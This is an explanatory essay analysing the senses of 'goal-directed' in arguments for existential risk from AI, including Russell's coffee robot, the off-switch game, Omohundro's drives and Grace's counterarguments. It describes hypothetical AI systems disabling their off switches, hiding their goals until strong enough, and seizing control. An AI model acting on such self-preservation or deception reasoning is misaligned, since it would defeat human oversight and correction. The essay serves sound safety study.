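# What "goal-directed" means in arguments for existential risk from AI

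## The argument from goals to self-preservation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. One of the older arguments that artificial intelligence poses such a risk is that advanced AI systems will have goals, that a system with a goal has a reason to keep running until it reaches that goal, and that advanced AI systems will therefore resist attempts to turn them off. The strength of this argument depends largely on what "goal-directed" means, and writers on AI use the phrase in several ways.

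### The standard form

At its shortest, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI will be goal-directed.
2. Goal-directed systems put their own survival first.
3. Therefore, transformative AI will put its own survival first.

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky used the term this way in 2016, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI that disempowered all humans would qualify. The definition covers only effects on the world and doesn't require goals, so the first premise is a prediction that could turn out false.

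The argument needs at least two more steps to get from self-preservation to existential risk, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) supplies both. The first is conflict with humans. People can turn machines off, so a system with a strong goal of preserving itself would have to find a way to stop them, and it would be safer still if it no longer depended on people. While it was weaker than humans, its best course would be to hide its goals and behave well until it had the means to act. The second step is loss of control. Bargains between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that such a balance would last between humans and much more intelligent machines. They compare the likely outcome to the arrival of an invasive species with large advantages over the native one.

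In this version of the argument, both steps depend on self-preservation. They also need separate support for the claims that the system is capable enough to win, has some way of acting on the world, and has goals that diverge from those of the people around it.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known illustration in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a June 2016 article for Scientific American. In the article, Russell argues that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, and even to kill anyone who might get in its way. Nobody has to build in a fear of death, because the robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. The line that people now repeat, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," appears in Russell's slides from January 2017,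 on the site of the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because doing so helps achieve something else. The robot's final goal is to deliver coffee. Opening the kitchen door and keeping the battery charged are instrumental goals, and if Russell is right, so is keeping the off switch out of reach. Self-preservation of this kind is quite unlike the human fear of death, which people have whatever their other goals are.

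A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, such as pushing when it reaches a closed door or picking up the cup when it reaches the counter. Bengio and colleagues explain that a policy can involve explicit planning, as in a chess program that searches through possible lines of play. It can also rest on learned responses, as in a neural network that proposes a chess move immediately. Two coffee robots could therefore behave identically on an ordinary morning but choose their actions through very different processes.

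A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The robot's utility function assigns 1 if the coffee is delivered and 0 if it isn't. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone turns the robot off on its way, and that it otherwise always delivers the coffee. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can first disable the switch without otherwise affecting the delivery, its expected utility is 1. A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected utility will disable the switch, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival itself.

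This result depends on the robot's reward and its model of the world. If tampering carried a penalty of 0.2, the robot would leave the switch alone, because disabling it would score 0.8 and leaving it would score 0.9. If the robot's model didn't include the switch, it wouldn't compare the two options at all. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a more careful version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and found that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except in the special case where the human is perfectly rational. The robot has reason to keep the switch working only if it is uncertain how good the outcome would be and treats the human's choice to press the switch or not as information about that.

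### Where the argument came from

The argument predates the coffee robot example. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility by its own standard, and the robot will act strongly to prevent being turned off.

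Omohundro's description of the system changes during that talk. At first, it is anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. By the time he reaches self-protection, the system is a robot that has a utility function and works to maximise it. He argues for this change on the grounds that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system able to rewrite itself would remove them and end up close to the rational agent of economic theory. Still, the step from pursuing a goal to maximising a utility function is a separate premise, and a critic can reject it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, but that very smart people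 continued to dispute it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more general and more guarded version of the argument. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often do something to further it if it is still around later, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom treated this as an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals and so will be widely pursued. He found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge, as in humans. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent goal because it averts trouble that would interfere with other goals. He also claimed only that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would, "under a fairly wide range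 of conditions", care about it to some degree, which is much weaker than the second premise's claim that they would put survival first.

Researchers still use this reasoning. Bengio and colleagues cite Omohundro, and their main reason for expecting self-preservation is that it is useful for achieving almost any other goal. They also mention routes that don't depend on the two premises. Someone might deliberately give an AI system a survival goal, because they want humanity replaced or just want a more human-like machine to talk to, and a system might also acquire one by imitating people. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines the case for existential risk before criticising it, and the outline opens with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) applies the reasoning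 to agents built on language models, with the caveat that it does not mean every AI system will try to protect itself.

### Equivocation

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument from goals to self-preservation looks valid because it appears to have the same form as "all ravens are birds, all birds have feathers, so all ravens have feathers." But an argument that appears to have this form is invalid if a key word changes meaning between premises, a fallacy called equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a familiar example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and therefore death is happiness. Both premises can be true if "end" means finish in the first and purpose in the second, but then the conclusion does not follow. Using one meaning throughout makes the argument valid but makes a premise false, the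 second if "end" means finish and the first if it means purpose.

In ordinary speech, two very different coffee machines can both be called goal-directed. One is a cart that follows a painted line from the kitchen, finds the line again if someone bumps it, and brings the coffee nearly every time. The other is Russell's robot, which predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. The second premise is at least plausible for the robot, but it is plainly false for the cart, because nothing in the cart compares a future in which it is running with one in which it is not. If the case for the first premise showed only that transformative AI will reliably get results, as the cart does, and the case for the second covered only machines like the robot, both premises could be true, but in different senses of "goal-directed", and nothing would follow about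 transformative AI.

Such a mismatch does not always make the argument fail. Suppose that every system that is goal-directed in a narrow, demanding sense is also goal-directed in a broad one. If the first premise holds in the narrow sense and the second in the broad sense, the conclusion follows, because the second premise covers every system in the narrow class. The argument fails when the first premise is broad and the second is narrow. Unfortunately, this combination is also the tempting one, because a broad sense makes it easier to show that AI will be goal-directed, while a narrow sense makes it easier to show that goal-directed systems protect themselves.

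In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make a similar objection to a related argument, which combines two claims: that superintelligent AI would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both claims but argue that the first concerns human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second concerns only skill in reaching goals that someone has supplied. They conclude that the two claims together do not imply existential risk. Häggström (2021) replies that the argument survives this objection.

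Showing that an argument equivocates removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A defender can answer by showing that both premises hold in the same sense of the term, or by adding a premise that connects the two senses, as Omohundro's appeal to self-improvement did.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

Equivocation requires an ambiguous word, one with more than one sense, such as "end", which has two meanings that can each be clear to a speaker. Some disputes over "goal-directed" concern vagueness instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* gives the example of wine prices. Most people would call a two-dollar bottle cheap and a five-hundred-dollar bottle expensive, but a fifty-dollar bottle is harder to classify, because "cheap" has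 a single meaning here with no sharp boundary. The linguist Christopher Kennedy warns in *Ambiguity and vagueness* that people often discuss the two together although they are distinct.

"Goal-directed" is both vague and ambiguous. It is vague because no clear number of obstacles must be overcome before the cart counts as reliably bringing coffee. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, as a matter of degree that depends on a system's goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to it). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The term is ambiguous because the cart and the robot may be goal-directed in different senses. Making the cart more reliable does not by itself make it a planner, though one might argue that only a planner could exceed some level of reliability.

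Vagueness can also undermine the argument, because the evidence may support only a modest degree of goal-directedness when the second premise needs a high one. Researchers can address vagueness by setting a threshold and measuring whether a system meets it, but measurement does not help with ambiguity until someone specifies which property to measure.

Related terms such as "agent" and "goal" are also imprecise. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and accepts that this includes corporations and thermostats. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. Russell's warning is about a much smaller class of agents, highly competent machines that pursue a fixed objective. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures,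 including self-preservation, and the very different, narrow targets that people program into digital systems. Carlsmith, who defends the case for risk, concedes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that unclear abstractions in this area are among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. He keeps the concepts because many worries about power-seeking AI centre on them.

For any theorem, experiment or incident that people cite in support of the argument, we therefore need to ask in which sense it shows that a system is goal-directed, and whether being goal-directed in that sense leads a system to protect itself. If a machine delivered a thousand cups, that would show it is goal-directed in the way the cart is, but not how it would respond if someone tried to switch it off.

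## Five senses of "goal-directed"

Writers on AI use "goal-directed" in at least five senses. Four test cases help tell them apart: a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off, a chess program that searches through possible moves, a language model agent asked to repair faulty software, and a human planning a trip. The language model agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

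### The outcome sense

A system is goal-directed in the outcome sense if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances. This idea spread with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that took shape in the 1940s. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

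The thermostat fits this description exactly. The chess program also counts, because it wins against many opponents from many positions. The language model counts if it can repair most of the programs people give it, and the human counts if she still reaches her destination after the airline cancels her flight.

A tester can check whether a system is goal-directed in this sense by disturbing it and seeing whether the outcome still comes about. Disturbances that never happen matter too, since a coffee cart that nobody bumps today would still have found its line again if someone had bumped it. The philosopher Tugby thinks there are reasons to state theories of this kind in terms of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. He also finds it difficult to state a theory that is not circular or trivial and has no counterexamples. A marble in a bowl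 shows the difficulty, because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, credits Katja Grace with the similar example of fire, which meets many proposed definitions of an agent but isn't one.

Nothing in this definition concerns what goes on inside a system, which makes it easy to apply to AI.

### The predictive sense

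A system is goal-directed in the predictive sense if treating it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour well. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move. She could work from the laws of physics and the state of the circuits, which he called the physical stance, or follow the instructions in the program, which he called the design stance. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. Her best hope was to take the intentional stance, which meant assuming that the computer wanted to win and knew the position, then working out the most rational move.

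*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turned this into a general procedure. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given those beliefs. In chess, this seldom predicts the exact move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

Dennett applies the method to humans, chess computers and even thermostats, which switch off the boiler once they "believe" that the room is warm enough. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that it stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew that it would stay put, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to exclude thermostats too. An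 animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but they can be grouped together by saying that the animal wants food. A thermostat's behaviour already has a single mechanical explanation, so there are no separate cases for a supposed desire to unify.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining language models. The stance works reasonably well for the coding task, where an observer can expect the model to keep editing until the tests pass, even without being able to predict the code it will write. MacDermott and colleagues based a numerical measure on Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

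The best evidence for goal-directedness in this sense is successful prediction of behavior in new circumstances. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then plays the new game perfectly, as if it is trying to win, while the table program keeps making moves that now lose.

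Shah notes that the coffee robot argument is also a prediction about a new situation, in which a human tries to turn the robot off. A goal that predicts the robot's behaviour on ordinary mornings may not predict its behaviour then, just as "trying to win" does not predict the table's behaviour under the new rules.

The predictive sense can also include systems that give us no reason to fear a takeover. Many people without technical training have no better model of their laptop than that it wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Shah traces the problem to an ambiguity in the claim that a system is predictable as pursuing a goal. It may mean that the goal predicts the system's behaviour precisely and accurately, or only that we know too little to have a better model. People once explained wind and rain by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they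 found better explanations. An argument for AI risk that relied on this kind of ignorance would be weak. Shah doesn't think anyone would explicitly endorse such an argument, but he worries that people may be relying on one without noticing.

One could reply that the definition wasn't meant to pick out dangerous systems, since a mouse is goal-directed too and isn't dangerous. On this view, the danger depends on how powerful the agent is in the best model of the system. That seems right, but it means that being goal-directed in the predictive sense isn't enough to make a system dangerous.

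It doesn't imply self-preservation either. Dennett puts survival first in his list of the basic desires that we attribute to people. In the 1971 paper he says that because natural selection has shaped the creatures on a distant planet, we can't suppose that they normally want their own destruction. But natural selection didn't shape chess computers, and a chess computer's opponents can predict its moves well without supposing that it wants to survive.

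### The planning sense

A system is goal-directed in the planning sense if it represents outcomes internally and chooses actions for their expected effects on those outcomes. Carlsmith's "agentic planning" is close to this. It means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He stresses planning because people use the word "trying" loosely. They may say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but they are less likely to say that it plans to.

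Carlsmith's model case is a human planning and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. She has some idea of what each choice would lead to and picks the choices whose results she rates highly. Pulling her hand away from a hot stove doesn't qualify, because it is more like a reflex. He excludes thermostats and includes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and MuZero, which also learns its own model of the game. He is unsure about AlphaStar, which carries out complex strategies over long games of StarCraft but may not represent their long-term consequences.

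He is also unsure about language models. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a model a planner, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. The coding agent comes closer when it lists the steps of a repair and then takes them. But it might only be reproducing programmers' usual routine, and its output might not show whether it is.

The natural place to look for evidence is inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to use a text map of a small maze to reach a goal square one move at a time. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as sequences of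 several planned moves. They recovered longer plans more easily before the model had reasoned in text, and the next move more easily afterwards. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run.

This is good evidence of planning, at least in a maze where the model can see everything. A coding task is much less tidy, and a successful probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it. A more direct test would be to alter the stored goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

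Planning requires more than search. Shah gives the example of a program that searches through its possible actions and picks one whose name begins with the letter A, regardless of what the action leads to.

### The maximising sense

A system is goal-directed in the maximising sense if its choices maximise the expected value of one utility function. It always takes the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given *a* and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. The classic source is the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Economists apply the theory to people, and Omohundro's chess-playing robot is also a maximiser.

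The words "as if" matter because the theory covers only what a system chooses, not how it chooses. Shah's lookup table calculates nothing during a game, but under the normal rules it makes exactly the same moves as a program that works out the best result.

A single utility function that fits all of a system's choices would be evidence that the system is goal-directed in this sense. But some function always fits unless there is a limit on which functions count. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which outcomes the function may depend on.

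If only room temperature counts, a thermostat roughly qualifies as goal-directed in this sense, because it has two options, on and off, and usually takes the better one. If only the result of the game counts, most chess programs fall short, because they can't search every line to the end and sometimes choose a losing move when a better one exists. Humans fall short too because, as Dennett remarks, nobody is perfectly rational or perfectly unforgetful.

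The maze experiment again provides some evidence about language models. Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in nearly 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. So it was not maximising its chance of reaching the goal by the shortest route. A utility function that gave some value to keys might fit these detours better, so the result counts against only one particular function. A coding agent that tidies up a file nobody asked it to touch may likewise be failing to maximise the goal it has, or maximising a slightly different one.

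### The far-reaching sense

A system is goal-directed in the far-reaching sense if it plans for large, long-term goals and pursues them even by extreme means. This sense is common among people who worry about existential risk, and Shah describes the concern as one about long-term goal-directed behaviour. Its fullest version requires six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
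- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice
- coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it revises the plan when circumstances change.

Carlsmith adds a related condition, strategic awareness, to planning. A system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world that can predict, about as accurately as a human could, what would happen if the system tried to keep people from switching it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

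The chess program fails for the same reason, although it plans ahead and compares outcomes. The thermostat has essentially none of the six abilities. Humans have all of them to some extent, and a few people devote their lives to goals they won't live to see achieved. But people also act from habit, follow moral rules even when this hinders their aims, and have conflicting desires. Humanity came to dominate the planet without anyone having to plan centuries ahead.

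The coding agent is harder to classify. It may plan well and recover flexibly from failed tests, but the task gives it no reason to try to affect what happens after the repair. Showing that it is goal-directed in the far-reaching sense would require evidence that distant consequences change its choices and that it turns to drastic means when ordinary ones fail.

### Far-sightedness and competence

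Far-sightedness features mostly in the definitions that AI safety researchers use. Psychologists and neuroscientists contrast goal-directed behaviour, which is deliberate, effortful and flexible, with habits, which are automatic, easy and rigid. A rat pressing a lever for food that will arrive in a second can be goal-directed by this standard. Dennett doesn't require far-sightedness either. AI safety researchers nearly always do, probably because the dangers that concern them, such as deception and hoarding resources, require a system that looks beyond the immediate result.

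Writers agree more on other points. Most expect a goal-directed system to adapt when its environment changes, and doubt that every possible utility function should count as a goal. Most also think a system needs only enough competence for its goal to show in its behaviour, since a poor chess player wants to win as much as a good one does. Definitions based on internal structure don't require even that. However, most accounts treat a system as more goal-directed the more efficiently it moves towards its goal, given what it believes.

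The far-reaching sense also combines how large a goal is with how strongly the system pursues it, though these can vary independently. AlphaZero pursues a tiny goal very strongly, while someone who gives five dollars a year to end world poverty pursues an enormous goal weakly. Russell's coffee robot has the small goal of getting a single cup of coffee, but pursues it so strongly that it disables its off switch. A system therefore doesn't need a large goal to resist shutdown, provided it pursues its goal without limit and its model of the world includes the switch.

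Most people pursue small goals within limits they never spell out. If a strike has closed the café, a customer who wanted coffee goes home without thinking of trying to settle the strike. An AI system might treat its tasks the same way. Two systems with the goal of proving the same theorem could have very different effects if one just thinks about the proof and the other first seizes all the computers it can reach.

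This also means that designers could make a system safer in separate ways. They could limit its goal, for example to outcomes within the next hour, so that it gains little from surviving longer. Or they could make it pursue its goal less strongly. One proposal, the quantiliser, picks at random from the top few per cent of possible actions instead of always taking the best, in the hope that most of those actions are effective without being extreme. If a coding agent works on a hard bug all night, that is some evidence of how strongly it pursues the task, but very little evidence of how large its goals are.

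### Goals as structures or as descriptions

These definitions reflect an older dispute about what a goal is. Realists think a goal is a structure inside the system, which someone could in principle find by examining it. Instrumentalists think a system has a goal if attributing one to it usefully describes its behaviour. The planning sense suits realists and the predictive sense suits instrumentalists, although Carlsmith draws on both views. He speaks of planners as really using models of the world, but requires only that a system work enough like a planner to justify the same predictions.

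Dennett's view, or at least his emphasis, changed between the two papers. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the reading that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He argued that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett's example involves Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A human overhears a woman's half of a phone call and gathers that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including those that make the driver brake to avoid a collision miles away. The Martian cannot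 explain how the human succeeded without these calculations. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern. He regards it as a further empirical question whether the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate internal state for each belief and desire, and he thinks the evidence for this is suggestive but not overwhelming.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They ask whether a mouse running towards cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or store it for later. Any goal could be specified in more detail, and they argue that this is a problem both for researchers who look inside a system and for those who observe it from outside. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such measurements capture only how well a formal model fits the system.

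That conclusion seems too strong, because an experimenter could answer some of their questions, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and watching the mouse. Still, the problem of detail is serious for the argument about self-preservation. "Deliver the coffee" and "deliver the coffee without touching the off switch" fit a robot's behaviour equally well when nobody reaches for the switch. The two goals differ only when someone does, which is the case that matters for the argument.

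The dispute matters in practice here because an instrumentalist must wait for that case to arise, or stage it, while a realist can hope to find the difference beforehand by examining the robot's internals. A system with bad goals might also behave well whenever that served those goals, which Arghal and colleagues give as another reason to look inside. But the two views may differ less as systems become more capable. Dennett points out that a thermostat's mechanism could just as easily regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, so we can learn little from its inner states about what it is for. A system with many senses and abilities would fit very few other roles, so if we can predict it successfully, we can infer much more about how it must be organised.

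### Which senses entail which

For a fixed goal, being goal-directed in one sense almost never implies being goal-directed in another. This table gives examples of systems that are goal-directed in the sense at the left of the row but not in the sense at the top of the column.

| | Not outcome | Not predictive | Not planning | Not maximising | Not far-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | – | marble in a bowl | coffee cart | coffee cart on a roundabout route | thermostat |
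| **Predictive** | hopeful lottery player | – | thermostat | human | mouse |
| **Planning** | beginner's chess program | badly confused planner | – | language model in the maze | AlphaZero |
| **Maximising** | robot with poor odds | randomly twitching robot | lookup table | – | lookup table |
| **Far-reaching** | failed revolutionary | badly confused revolutionary | none: entailed | revolutionary with shifting priorities | – |

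The marble reliably reaches the bottom of the bowl, but, as with Dennett's lectern, supposing that it wants to get there predicts nothing we didn't already know. The lottery player's behavior is highly predictable from her desire to be rich and her belief that a ticket might make her rich, but she doesn't get rich. A robot with poor odds takes the best action available and still fails 99 times in 100.

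Planning comes close to entailing predictability, because an observer who knows what a planner wants and believes can usually predict what it will do by treating it as pursuing a goal. The confused planner is a borderline case, since its model of the world may be so mistaken, or its reasoning so erratic, that nobody could work out what it will do next. On Carlsmith's looser standard, planning does entail predictability, because a system counts as a planner only if its behaviour is predictable in roughly this way. Maximisers are similarly predictable if their utility functions are simple and we can work out the best action ourselves. The twitching robot is a maximiser but isn't predictable, because its utility function is just a list of its twitches, which nobody could write down in advance.

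The only strict entailment among the five senses is that a system that is goal-directed in the far-reaching sense is also goal-directed in the planning sense, because the far-reaching sense is defined to include planning. Evidence that AI systems will be goal-directed in the far-reaching sense would therefore support a second premise about planners in general. But most of the readily available evidence is about results and predictions, so a conclusion about planners needs a further premise. One candidate is that no system could succeed at a wide enough variety of unfamiliar tasks without planning. This is plausible for tasks like running a company, where a table of ready-made responses would be impossibly large, but it is a claim about how capable systems must work and needs its own evidence. Even if it is true, it shows only that these systems plan, and their goals may be as limited as AlphaZero's.

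## The charge of equivocation and the replies

In her 2022 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace accuses a longer argument than the one about self-preservation of equivocation. Both arguments start from the premise that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The longer one adds that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future.

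### Grace's objection

Grace lists three forces that might make AI systems goal-directed. The first is economic, since people will pay for systems that can work out on their own how to achieve a given objective. Training may also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Finally, systems with some goal-directedness may acquire more over time, according to coherence arguments such as Omohundro's point that inconsistent preferences waste resources.

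Grace then asks what "goal-directed" has to mean for the next part of the argument, the claim that most goals would be disastrous. Utility maximisation would be enough to support this claim. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that affects the outcomes it values, which could include most of the resources in the universe, and this sets it against everyone else who needs them. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

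Grace says a utility function doesn't have this effect if it is easily satisfied or concerns only the near future. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. So the dangerous case is a maximiser whose goal is hard to satisfy and extends well into the future. She questions whether financial incentives, training and coherence push AI systems towards becoming such maximisers, or only towards something weaker that people also call goal-directed.

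According to Grace, the difference matters because a system inclined towards an outcome doesn't necessarily have an interest in everything that would help bring it about. It may tend to bring about the outcome in many circumstances and still pass up a good opportunity to do so. The coffee cart finds its painted line again after a bump, but if someone opens a door that halves the distance, it will keep following the line. To take every worthwhile opportunity, a system has to judge all its options by one consistent standard, which is part of being a maximiser but isn't required for being reliable.

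### Pseudo-agents

Grace calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function a pseudo-agent. Every goal-directed thing that exists, including humans, is strictly a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can carry out. The important difference between systems is how close they come to it. Grace imagines improving an ordinary thermostat, first by giving it a better algorithm and then by giving it control of the windows. After many more improvements, it takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, even if that means buying research or building a mining empire. Humans may not be very far along this scale, but she thinks they are far enough along to be alarming. She also suspects that there is more than one scale, since a system that weighs its options consistently may have no tendency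 to modify itself to become more consistent.

Weak pseudo-agents, in her terms, greatly raise the chance of some outcome while behaving less like maximisers than humans do. Her example is a machine that tidies a house using only a huge number of if-then reflexes. If its body is in the hallway, for instance, it moves north. The designers chose a rule for every position so that following the rules leaves the house tidy, but nothing in the machine compares a tidy house with an untidy one. We therefore shouldn't expect it to discover a strange new way of tidying, or to cope well with a different floor plan. It also has no tendency to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes happen to alter its own rules.

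The tidier is goal-directed in the outcome sense, at least in its own house. But the second premise is false of it, because if someone walks over to switch it off, it follows the rule for its current position, which will concern the hallway or the kitchen.

Grace suggests that a machine like this could do useful work, such as tidying a house or running someone's social media presence. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to the reflex machine than to a maximiser, though she added that the systems of the time weren't the ones to worry about. The language model in the maze experiment, which showed signs of planning its moves, already looks rather different.

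However, her argument doesn't need the tidier to be typical. She also imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategically and forecast the market, but they behave like a person with the same aim and don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Since such systems can plan without being ready to use any means that works, even good evidence that AI systems plan would leave a gap in the argument for existential risk.

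It is also not obvious that customers would pay for maximisers. If maximisers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less extreme, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects more goal-directedness than would be best for society, because some of the damage would affect people other than the customers.

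### Unknown forces and an unknown threshold

Grace's other objection is about quantity, and settling on one sense of the word would not answer it. Any forces that push AI systems towards goal-directedness, such as the pressure towards coherence, have finite strength, so they would change a particular system at some limited rate. If a utility maximiser is goal-directed enough to cause a disaster and a rock isn't, there is also a threshold somewhere between them. Unless someone investigates both the rate and the threshold, pointing to a force doesn't show that it will push any system past the threshold within a given time.

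This is a problem of vagueness rather than ambiguity, and people who take the risk seriously have admitted similar things. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six researchers who work on that risk. One thought that the systems of the time were probably not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. This researcher said that the case would be more convincing once systems were more goal-directed, but that nobody knew how goal-directed they would become.

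In one of the futures Grace imagined, most of the demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. That no longer describes the market well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes AI systems as becoming able to operate independently in pursuit of a goal. Researchers can track how far this has gone using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes about half the time. But as *Math for AI safety* points out, the time horizon measures behaviour on benchmark tasks and involves no definition of a goal. A longer horizon is evidence of more goal-directedness in the outcome sense, but it doesn't show at what horizon, if any, a system would start to resist being switched off.

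### Using the outcome sense throughout

Some defenders of the case for risk have replied to Grace by using "goal-directed" only in the outcome sense. They expect people to build goal-directed systems simply because people want to achieve things. Their reply doesn't mention utility functions. They also expect capable systems to represent their goals internally, but their argument doesn't rely on this. If a system only gives advice, they count it and the people who follow its advice as one goal-directed system.

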